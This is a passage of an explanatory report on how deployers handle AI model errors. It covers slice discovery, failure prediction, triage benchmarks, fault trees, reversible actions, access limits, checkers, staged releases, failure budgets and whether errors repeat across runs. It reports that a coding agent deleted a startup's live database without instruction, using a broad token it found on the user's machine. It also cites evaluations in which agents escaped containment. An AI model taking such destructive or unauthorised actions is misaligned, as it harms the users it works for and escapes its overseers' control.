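| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery tool | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, and the study had 15 participants. More worryingly, slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than slices overall. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a participant's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two tools. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

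Johnson and colleagues think the tools themselves cause some of the mistakes. A tool that looks for errors may pick out the snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out the ones the model found, so the slice looks like proof that the model fails in snow.

### False alarms

Chance alone will also produce bad-looking slices if the search is wide enough. Suppose a model errs at random on 10% of cases, and a developer checks 200 slices of 50 cases each. Each slice has a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors, which is at least twice the average rate. The developer should expect about five of these slices and might find a plausible explanation for each.

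The remedy is to test the suspect slices again on new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did with the students' descriptions. If the developer collects 200 new cases for each suspect slice and keeps only the slices with at least 30 errors, it will keep fewer than 2% of the slices flagged by luck and about 97% of the slices with a true error rate of 20%.

But new cases may be hard to find. If a slice makes up 1% of the deployer's work, finding 200 examples of it takes about 20,000 cases. A false alarm also does less damage than a missed slice when people can easily take over the work, so a cautious deployer might exclude all five slices first and test them later.

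### Failures without a name

A more basic objection is that every method finds slices only along features that a person or program can represent. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about their images. Domino works around missing labels, but an embedding trained on pictures and captions will mostly capture what people describe in captions.

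In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for failures that captions would probably miss. They measured the balance of broad shading and fine detail in each X-ray, which depends partly on the equipment, and grouped X-rays with a similar balance without using any medical information. The model's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some comparisons almost twice as much.

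Part of that variation may reflect differences between hospitals, because the comparison pooled X-rays from four collections. But when the researchers examined each unfamiliar collection separately, nearly all contained a group with clearly worse results. Some group will always have the worst results, so these findings need to be checked on new cases, like any other suspect slice.

The study suggests that a slice can be useful even if nobody can describe it. A computer can calculate an X-ray's profile before the model processes it and send X-rays with unusual profiles to a radiologist. The researchers pooled the profiles that were rare in the test into one group. The model's AUC was often lower for this group, though it was higher for two conditions in the Spanish collection.

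### Predicting failure from what a task demands

General-purpose language models handle requests too varied for any list of slices to cover. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping the demands of tasks instead. The method, ADeLe, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

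First, a language model rates each question on 18 scales, following written instructions with examples for every level. The scales cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual the question is. They run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The model under test then answers 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

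Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a rough prediction. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has a 2. To predict more precisely, the researchers train a simple statistical model on the ratings and on which questions the tested model got right. This prediction is based on the question and the model's past results, unlike a confidence score, which usually comes from the model that answers.

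The researchers tested the predictions on 15 language models. The figures are AUCs for separating the questions a model got right from those it got wrong:

| Questions to predict | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. ADeLe's predicted probabilities also differed from the true success rates by an average of only about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

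Microsoft's article about the work, *ADeLe*, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, 0.88. GPT-4o's AUC on new tasks was 0.85, and AUC is not the share of predictions that are correct.

The value of a map of this quality to a deployer depends on how many errors it keeps out. o1 got 15.7% of the questions wrong. A deployer could lower that rate by withholding the fifth of questions that o1 is predicted to be least likely to get right. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the error rate on the remaining questions falls to about 7% with an AUC of 0.85, but only to about 11% with an AUC of 0.71. The map is therefore weakest on unfamiliar kinds of work, where a deployer has the least other evidence.

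GPT-4o and o1 are also old models by now. Zhou and colleagues already had too few questions hard enough for o1, so mapping a current model's failures would require harder ones.

### Where language-model agents go wrong

A newer tool looks for patterns in agents' mistakes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list, along with GPT-6.1, a slower model that reasons first. The 19,663 test situations came from sources such as household simulations, text games and customer service. In each one, a system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked.

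Confining agents to situations they understand would have lowered error rates very little here, although one might expect agents to go wrong mainly when they misunderstand the situation. GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in 11.6% of all situations and in 10.5% of those where it answered every factual question correctly. For JEV, a commercial fast system, the same restriction lowers the error rate from 23.7% to 20.8%.

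All 14 of the competent fast systems chose wrongly in the same 141 situations despite getting every fact right, an overlap that would not be expected by chance. The errors have a pattern, but a deployer needs to know what those situations have in common to draw a boundary around them.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest another way to confine a model, which is to give it only part of the job. In some of the situations they generated, the facts fully determined the right action. When ordinary code chose the action from a model's own factual answers, the code's choice was right 96% to 100% of the time. A deployer with clear rules could let the model read the situation and leave the decision to a program.

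### Triage in Nigerian clinics

Different error patterns also call for different safeguards. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, July 2026) tested three language models on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, whose AI platform serves 50 Nigerian clinics. They wrote 200 fictional cases of feverish illness based on statistics from real patients. The correct decision was "refer now" for 100 cases, "refer today" for 60 and "treat here" for 40.

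By the study's older safety measure, all three models scored 100%, because none of them kept an emergency at the clinic. The counts behind that score differ greatly:

| Model | Emergencies referred "today" instead of "now" (of 100) | "Refer today" patients kept at the clinic (of 60) | Patients referred too urgently (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 21 | 43 |
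| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 29 | 2 |

Claude's pattern is tolerable if the hospitals can take the extra patients. Llama 3.3 70B caught every emergency, but 21 of its 52 "treat here" decisions were wrong, so a nurse should check every "treat here" decision before the patient goes home. Llama 3.1 8B downgrades emergencies, and for a model that does this, Gabriel and Olawuyi suggest that a doctor review every "refer today" decision on a patient with severe signs. A doctor who reviewed all of Llama 3.1 8B's "refer today" decisions, whether or not the patient had severe signs, would review more than half of the patients in the test.

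(The study's summary table also lists Llama 3.3 70B as a model that downgrades emergencies, although it referred all 100 immediately. The counts are a safer guide than the labels.)

The best model depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with Llama 3.3 70B, Claude refers 27 more patients too urgently and wrongly keeps 17 fewer at the clinic. If all over-referrals are equally bad, Claude is the better choice whenever wrongly keeping a patient is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an over-referral. Llama 3.3 70B could be the better choice in a district where the only hospital is full. Llama 3.1 8B is much harder to justify, because it would beat Llama 3.3 70B only if over-referrals were nearly twice as bad as delayed emergencies.

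Gabriel and Olawuyi report a different winner in each of three settings, but their figures support this less well than they suggest. When emergencies were the priority, a fixed rule that refers everybody immediately had the lowest cost, at 0.70 units per patient against Claude's 0.91. When hospital places were scarce, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest cost at 1.31, barely ahead of a rule that refers everybody "today", at 1.33. In the balanced setting, they put Llama 3.3 70B slightly ahead of Claude, at 1.86 against 1.91. However, their own error counts and cost table put Claude ahead, at 0.71 to 0.90 against 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on how urgently the models referred the mildest cases.

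The researchers deliberately made half of the test cases emergencies to strain the models. In a clinic with far fewer emergencies, a rule of referring every patient would look much worse, and so would Claude's tendency to over-refer.

### When the model changes

A map of a model's failures describes only one version of the model, and a hosted model's behaviour may drift even without an announced update. Li and colleagues reran JEV's decisions after five days, and 96.3% of the 2,783 matched. The other 103 or so may reflect a change to the model or just random variation. They would hardly affect a map if they were scattered, but if they all fell within one 5% slice (139 decisions), they would change most of the decisions in it.

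The seriousness of this objection depends on how much money and work it takes to map the failures again. This is often cheap when a computer can mark the answers. Li and colleagues paid $8.79 to run JEV on their whole benchmark of 65,228 items, and $642 to run GPT-6.1. A deployer could afford to repeat a test like that with every new version, and even once a week with a model as cheap as JEV. The map for collapsed lungs was harder to make because a radiologist had to record which X-rays showed a drain. A deployer can reuse those labels for a new model, but has to search again for unexpected patterns in its errors.

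Distribution shift can also make a map of a model's failures outdated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that new treatments leave new marks on medical images, which can make an existing list of subgroups obsolete.

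## The view that systems should be built to survive any error

Because a description of where a model fails goes out of date, some engineers prefer a design that doesn't depend on one. They assume the model may fail at any moment for unknown reasons, and they build the rest of the system so that such a failure does little harm.

Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* sets out this approach. Kästner expects better models to make fewer mistakes, but wants designers to assume that any prediction may be wrong. He also warns them not to think of mistakes as random. A driverless train's obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still consistently miss people in wheelchairs. Platform screen doors would keep those passengers off the track even if nobody knew about the fault.

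Governments now give similar advice about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends giving agents as little access as possible, making them stop safely when something goes wrong, and keeping the ability to restore an earlier version.

### A fault tree for a train door

Hazard analysis is the study of which failures could lead a system to cause harm. One method, the fault tree, starts from the harm and works backwards. In Kästner's example, the harm is a passenger trapped in a driverless train's door. A vision model that uses a camera and a pressure sensor in the door can each keep it from closing, so a passenger is trapped only if both systems fail or a human operator overrides them.

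Analysts trace each of these failures to its causes, and those causes to their own, until they reach "basic events", which they do not break down further. Kästner recommends treating a wrong prediction as a basic event, because engineers can rarely say exactly why a model failed.

The numbers below are invented. They count failures per million occasions on which somebody is standing in a closing door.

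| Basic event | Per million |
| --- | --- |
| The model misses the person | 1,000 |
| The camera is broken | 100 |
| The light is too poor | 400 |
| The pressure sensor registers nothing | 100 |
| The sensor's software crashes | 400 |
| An operator overrides both systems | 1 |

The vision system fails 1,500 times per million and the pressure system 500 times. If they fail independently, the chance of a trapped passenger is about

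0.0015 × 0.0005 + 0.000001 = 0.00000175,

or 1.75 per million. With the vision system alone it would be about 1,500 per million.

Engineers can also use the tree to choose between repairs. A model that makes a tenth as many errors would lower the total to 1.30. Making the door stay open whenever the sensor's software crashes would lower it to 1.15 and would probably cost much less. The override contributes more than half of the original total because it can cause the harm by itself.

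But the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose that all 1,000 of the model's misses are small children's hands, and that the sensor's 100 failures are on the same hands because they press too lightly. Each part still fails as often as before, but the two now fail together about 100 times per million. This raises the total to about 102, nearly 60 times the first estimate. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of agents in a multi-agent system without evidence that the agents fail independently. The door's designers therefore need to know whether the sensor misses the same hands as the model, but not why the model misses them.

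Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from each part's possible failures to their consequences. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to put at the top of a fault tree, such as a detector that detects a person who isn't there and holds the train in the station. Kästner stresses that neither method guarantees a complete list.

### Making actions reversible

A mistake may do only brief harm if people can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can be made good at a known and limited cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. For an exact reversal, the system must hold a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it on its own, and no outsider can have seen or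 acted on the change. Deleting a sent email doesn't meet the last requirement, because the recipient may already have read it.

A deployer can sort actions this way without knowing how the model fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that the mix of reversible and irreversible actions depends on the agent's tools (functions it can call, such as one that edits a file), so the deployer can work it out before the task begins.

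Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 such tools. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 of 148 and rated 67 as harder to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classifications.

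The two figures are compatible because one covers the tools available and the other covers how agents used their tools, with about half of that use in software engineering. Even a rate of 0.8% adds up over a long job. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call.

Undoing a mistake can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A program that merged the versions kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

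The burden of asking permission is easier to measure. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks through a gate that asks a person before any action in the last three classes. The gate would have asked roughly 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have passed without a question.

Some harms cannot be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that the ability to reverse past decisions was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer. Delay can help, since a wrong insulin dose on an order form can be corrected until a nurse gives the injection. Where delay is impossible, the system has to prevent the mistake. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

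### Limiting what an agent can reach

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It found a token, a kind of stored password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account.

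Railway already had safeguards against this. It offered tokens limited to a single project, held data deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, and kept backups. But the agent's command went through an older route that deleted data immediately, and the same command made the backups look unavailable. The 48-hour hold and the backups seemed to be separate safeguards, but they failed for the same reason, as the camera and the pressure sensor did with children's hands. Railway later recovered the data. It now holds all deletions for 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

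A narrower token would have prevented the loss, and a deployer can choose one by knowing what access the job needs, without knowing why agents delete databases. But an agent with too little access gets stuck. When Anthropic studied why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's own process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

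The comparison with unreliable machine parts is also limited because an agent, unlike a faulty pressure sensor, may find a way out that engineers overlooked. Pan and colleagues cite cyber security evaluations in which agents escaped containment or reached real systems through open connections. They want a separate program, which the agent cannot change or switch off, to approve each action before it takes effect.

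### Checking outputs and falling back

In what Kästner calls the doer-checker pattern, one component acts and another checks for mistakes. Checking a model's answer directly is usually hard, since a program that could compute the right answer would make the model unnecessary. Checkers therefore often monitor the effects of the model's output. If a model controls a train's speed, for example, a checker can use a motion sensor to detect that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve and apply the brakes.

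A crude check can be worth a lot. Take the hospital whose model copies 10,000 prescriptions a month, and suppose that 10 of the 200 errors fall on critical prescriptions, so that the hospital loses 13,500 euros a month. It adds a simple program that compares each dose with the usual range for the drug and sends anything outside the range to staff. If the program catches *c* of the 10 critical errors and no routine ones, and wrongly stops 2% of the correct copies, the monthly result in euros is

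20,000*c* − 17,420.

The model is worth using if the check catches at least one critical error a month, and catching eight would earn the hospital 142,580 euros. Catching none would leave it 3,920 euros worse off than without the check. The hospital doesn't need to know why the model misreads doses, but the program has to be able to detect the dangerous kinds of error. A tenfold overdose will probably fall outside the range, but a normal dose of the wrong drug will not.

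Using a second language model as the checker may help less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. A good checker uses different information from the system it checks. For example, a pressure sensor can back up a camera in the dark, when a second camera would fail too.

Checks are more valuable in long tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent which succeeds at 95% of steps will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), if its failures are independent. Now suppose that a check spots every failed step and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 95% of the time. (*From Determinism to Delegation* calls 36% an upper bound because errors are often correlated, but correlation can also raise the figure. If all the failures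 fell in the same 5% of tasks, the other 95% would succeed.)

Retrying doesn't help if the failure is systematic, because the agent will make the same mistake. The system then needs a fallback. Kästner's example is a train that loses its laser distance sensor and continues on cameras alone, driving more slowly and keeping further from possible obstacles. The hospital can go back to copying by hand.

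A fallback works only if someone notices that the model has failed, though they don't need to know why. The fallback also has to be ready to use. If the model goes down one morning, the hospital needs enough staff to copy more than 300 prescriptions that day, and they have to remember how. Some fallbacks are themselves dangerous. An agent that files invoices can safely stop and wait for a person, but a triage tool that does so at night may leave urgent messages unread until morning.

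### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a deployer first uses a new system for a small share of users or cases, then widens its use as results come in. A rollback rule specifies in advance which results will lead the deployer to return everyone to the old version.

The reason for caution is familiar from ordinary software. On 18 November 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had serious failures across its network for over two hours, and on 5 December it failed again for 28% of the applications it serves. Cloudflare (2025) responded with a plan called "Fail Small". It has since finished the work, which included safer configuration changes and limits on how far a failure can spread. Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages.

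A small trial can easily miss a rare failure, however. If a model fails once per 10,000 requests and the trial has 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing any failure is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5%.

The trial will probably look perfect. If the full service handles 100,000 requests a day, its release will then bring about ten failures daily.

Suppose the deployer could tolerate one failure a day, or one per 100,000 requests. A rollback rule can go wrong by withdrawing a tolerable version or by keeping the bad one, which fails ten times as often:

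| Requests in the trial | Roll back after | Chance of withdrawing the tolerable version | Chance of keeping the bad version | Expected failures from the bad version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 failure | 1% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 1 failure | 26% | 5% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 2 failures | 4% | 20% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 4 failures | 2% | 1% | 10 |

The last rule is reliable, but a bad version would cause about ten failures if the trial ran to the end. A staged release is therefore an acceptable way to detect a bad version if each failure is a misfiled invoice, but not if each failure could kill someone.

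A 30,000-request trial takes three days if 10% of requests go to the new version, and a month if 1% do. The expected number of failures is the same, but the slower trial is safer when failures take time to notice. If people need three days to notice one, the bad version will cause another three failures in that time at 10% of traffic, and 30 at full release.

The deployer doesn't need to know the error pattern, but the trial cases must be a random sample of the work. An insurer whose model fails on transferred policies would not discover this from a trial at a branch that handles none. Even a random sample will miss cases that arrive only in December if the trial runs in another month. The deployer also has to keep the old version running and repeat the trial whenever the model changes.

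Deployers can also widen an agent's authority in stages. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes a common sequence in which the agent at first only makes proposals, then acts but needs human approval for important steps, and finally acts alone within fixed permissions.

### Failure budgets

A failure budget sets how many failures a deployer will accept. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes four, depending on what the system is for:

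| Use | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-critical | Medical triage, credit decisions | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Summarising documents | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototype | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Suppose a lender's model handles 100,000 credit requests in a month, with one critical failure and one of high severity. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, so the lender has used 5% of its budget. (Bajaj's own table gives 50% for this example and marks it as a warning, but that contradicts the formula.)

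The budget makes a deployer decide what it will tolerate before it chooses a model. But the proposed numbers are generous. Even the strictest class would allow the lender 33 critical failures a month. The weights are also too close together for a case like the hospital's, where a critical error costs 400 times as much as a routine one. If ten of its 200 errors moved from routine to critical prescriptions, the hospital's gain would become a loss, but the weighted total would rise only from 100 to 125, counting routine errors as low severity. A deployer that can estimate its costs should derive the weights from them.

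*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable if it acts alone. If the reviewer catches nine in ten failures, 1% of tasks end badly, so an agent without a reviewer would need 99% reliability to match that.

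People do not obviously follow this principle in practice. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Complex tasks offer more opportunities to fail, though they are not always riskier.

### Errors that nobody notices

Undo buttons, fallbacks, rollback rules and failure budgets depend on somebody noticing the failure. Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and found that 19 raised no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. In one, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's statements with the airline's rules.

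The incidents come from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, so they may not be typical. But delays in detecting them are a problem for any safeguard with a deadline. The median time to detection was 72 hours, so a 48-hour undo window would have closed before people discovered at least half of the incidents.

A deployer can look for silent errors by checking a random sample of outputs, but this takes a lot of time when errors are rare. At one failure per 10,000 requests, a reviewer who spends a minute on each output will need about 167 hours to find one. Limits on access work even when nobody notices a failure, which is a good reason to put them in place first. They cannot stop an agent from making a harmful mistake within its permissions, such as giving a customer the wrong information.

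### When safeguards use up the benefit

Every safeguard reduces the savings from using the model. Suppose a pharmacist checks all 10,000 copies at 15 euros each, and each correct copy saves the hospital 20 euros. Even if the pharmacist catches every error, only 46,000 of the 196,000 euros in monthly savings remain. At 20 euros a check, the hospital would lose money. If the model copied only routine prescriptions, with no checks, the hospital would save about 176,000 euros.

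Safeguards can also weaken one another. Kästner notes that people who see too many prompts start dismissing them unread, so adding an approval step for minor actions may make approval of dangerous ones less reliable. A deployer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on safeguards for the few actions that could do the most harm. For repetitive tasks of little value, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to cut back or stop the tasks instead.

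## Are a model's errors consistent or random?

The value of a retry or a second opinion depends on whether a model repeats its mistakes when given the same case again. Running the model several times and taking the majority answer removes most errors that occur only occasionally. This doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, but a deployer can find such cases by testing and avoid using the model for them.

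### What a vote can fix

Suppose a model that approves or refuses claims gets 10% of them wrong, and the deployer runs each claim three times and takes the majority decision. If every run has the same independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong when two or three runs fail:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the model instead fails on the same tenth of claims every time, the vote still gets 10% wrong. There are also cases in between:

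| Source of the 10% error rate | Errors after a vote of three | Claims on which the runs disagree | Errors left if a person decides those claims correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim goes wrong 10% of the time | 2.8% | 27% | 0.1% |
| A fifth of claims go wrong half the time | 10% | 15% | 2.5% |
| A tenth of claims always go wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Majority voting across runs doesn't fix every random error. It has no effect on claims the model gets wrong half the time, and it increases the error rate on claims the model gets wrong more often than that. At a 70% error rate, the majority of three runs is wrong 78% of the time. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning on such claims, and checking for it takes the deployer three runs and some staff time.

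Errors that vary randomly from run to run can still be concentrated in one kind of case. The insurer's model B, for example, may misread the same 200 of the 500 letters about transferred policies every time, or it may have a 40% chance of misreading each one on any given run. In the second case, taking the majority answer from three runs lowers the error rate on those letters only from 40% to 35%. Either way, the insurer can send all 500 letters to staff.

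### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high have bias, and scales whose readings jump around the true weight have variance.

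Statisticians usually separate consistent from random error by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same task repeatedly. The variation in its answers comes from the random choices a language model makes as it writes and, in their multiple-choice tests, from changing the sample questions placed before the real one.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

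error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions ÷ sum of error over all questions.

At 0, the model's errors are fully consistent. At 1, its average answer is right and all of its error is scatter.

The coding tasks show what this means in practice. The researchers checked each program with unit tests, small automatic checks that it either passes or fails. If the model's programs pass a test in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, which splits into

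(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second part by the total gives *p*. A test that the model passes in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that it passes in 10% of runs has 0.1. Over a set of pass/fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after a failed one. A deployer needs to know this chance before paying for retries.

Hägele and colleagues ran these experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions, with three runs each.

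### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. This held in every kind of task when the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them. They also split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were much more scattered in the longer one. The same was true of programming attempts that took more steps.

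Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while error-incoherence on the hardest ones stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

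Two further results suggest that more capable systems fail less consistently. In the first, the researchers trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The second comes from an earlier survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence, but only 11 people did the ranking.

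Averaging several answers worked as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's error is 0.10, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.06 is variance. With *E* answers averaged, the error is

0.04 + 0.06/*E*.

Three answers bring it down to 0.06 and six to 0.05, but no number of answers brings it below 0.04. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

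Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for agents that take real actions, because there is usually no way to undo one attempt before the next. For example, a deployer can average a model's three answers about a refund before anyone acts on them, but can't average three refunds that an agent has already issued.

### Objections to the hot mess study

Critics objected that "incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance, doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.20, half of it variance, and its replacement has an error of 0.04, three-quarters of it variance. The new model is more "incoherent", even though its consistent error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.03. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Critics also complained that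 the word "incoherent" suggests a claim about whether a model pursues goals, when the study measured only whether its errors repeat.

Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their online summary. In it, they explain that they are mainly interested in what errors look like, not how often they occur. They also call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which is more cautious than the paper's statement that larger models are "often" more incoherent, and fits the results better. A deployer can calculate the remaining consistent error by multiplying the total error by one minus the error-incoherence.

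Another objection is that difficulty may explain the effect of length, because models reason longer about harder questions. But more failures do not automatically raise error-incoherence, which equals the success rate on a single pass/fail test and is therefore lower on harder tests. Comparing attempts at the same question also holds difficulty constant. Critics replied that on some questions a short argument can support only one option, while a long one can make a plausible case for several. The questions themselves would then make answers vary more across longer attempts, whichever model was used.

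The experiments do not rule this out, so they do not establish that longer reasoning makes errors vary more between runs. The correlation can still help a deployer, because on tasks that take a model a long time, a larger share of its errors will probably change from run to run, and repeated runs are more likely to expose them by disagreeing. But length is a poor sign that a particular answer is wrong, since longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

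Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI accidents may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of unintended goals. Critics doubt that tests that use small models and multiple-choice questions can support a forecast about far more capable systems. The models in the study are already well behind current ones, so a deployer should repeat the measurement on its own model.

### Five runs of the same task

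*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, covers newer models and tasks closer to office work. The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same outcome.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user words a request differently.
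- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times.

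For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. Suppose it always succeeds on six tasks out of ten, always fails on two, succeeds four times out of five on another and three times out of five on the last. Its accuracy is 74% and its consistency score is (8 + 0.36 + 0.04)/10 = 0.84.

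A high outcome consistency score can mean that an agent reliably succeeds or that it reliably fails. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows scores between 0.58 and 0.84 for the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, which got 79.2% of tasks right, and the least accurate, which got 12.9% right, both scored 0.84.

Scores from the study's first version are too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula overstated the spread of results and gave a score of 0 to every task where the five runs did not all succeed or all fail. The corrected score is slightly too high as an estimate of the score the agent would get over many runs. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between successes and failures.

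### How many failures come back

The published scores also allow a rough answer to whether agents' failures are consistent. Outcome consistency and error-incoherence both depend on *p*(1 − *p*), so one can be converted into the other. With five runs per task, and after correcting for the small number of runs, the chance that a failed attempt would succeed on a retry is about

(5/16) × (1 − consistency)/(1 − accuracy).

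Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives its accuracy on both benchmarks, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives its consistency on the second.

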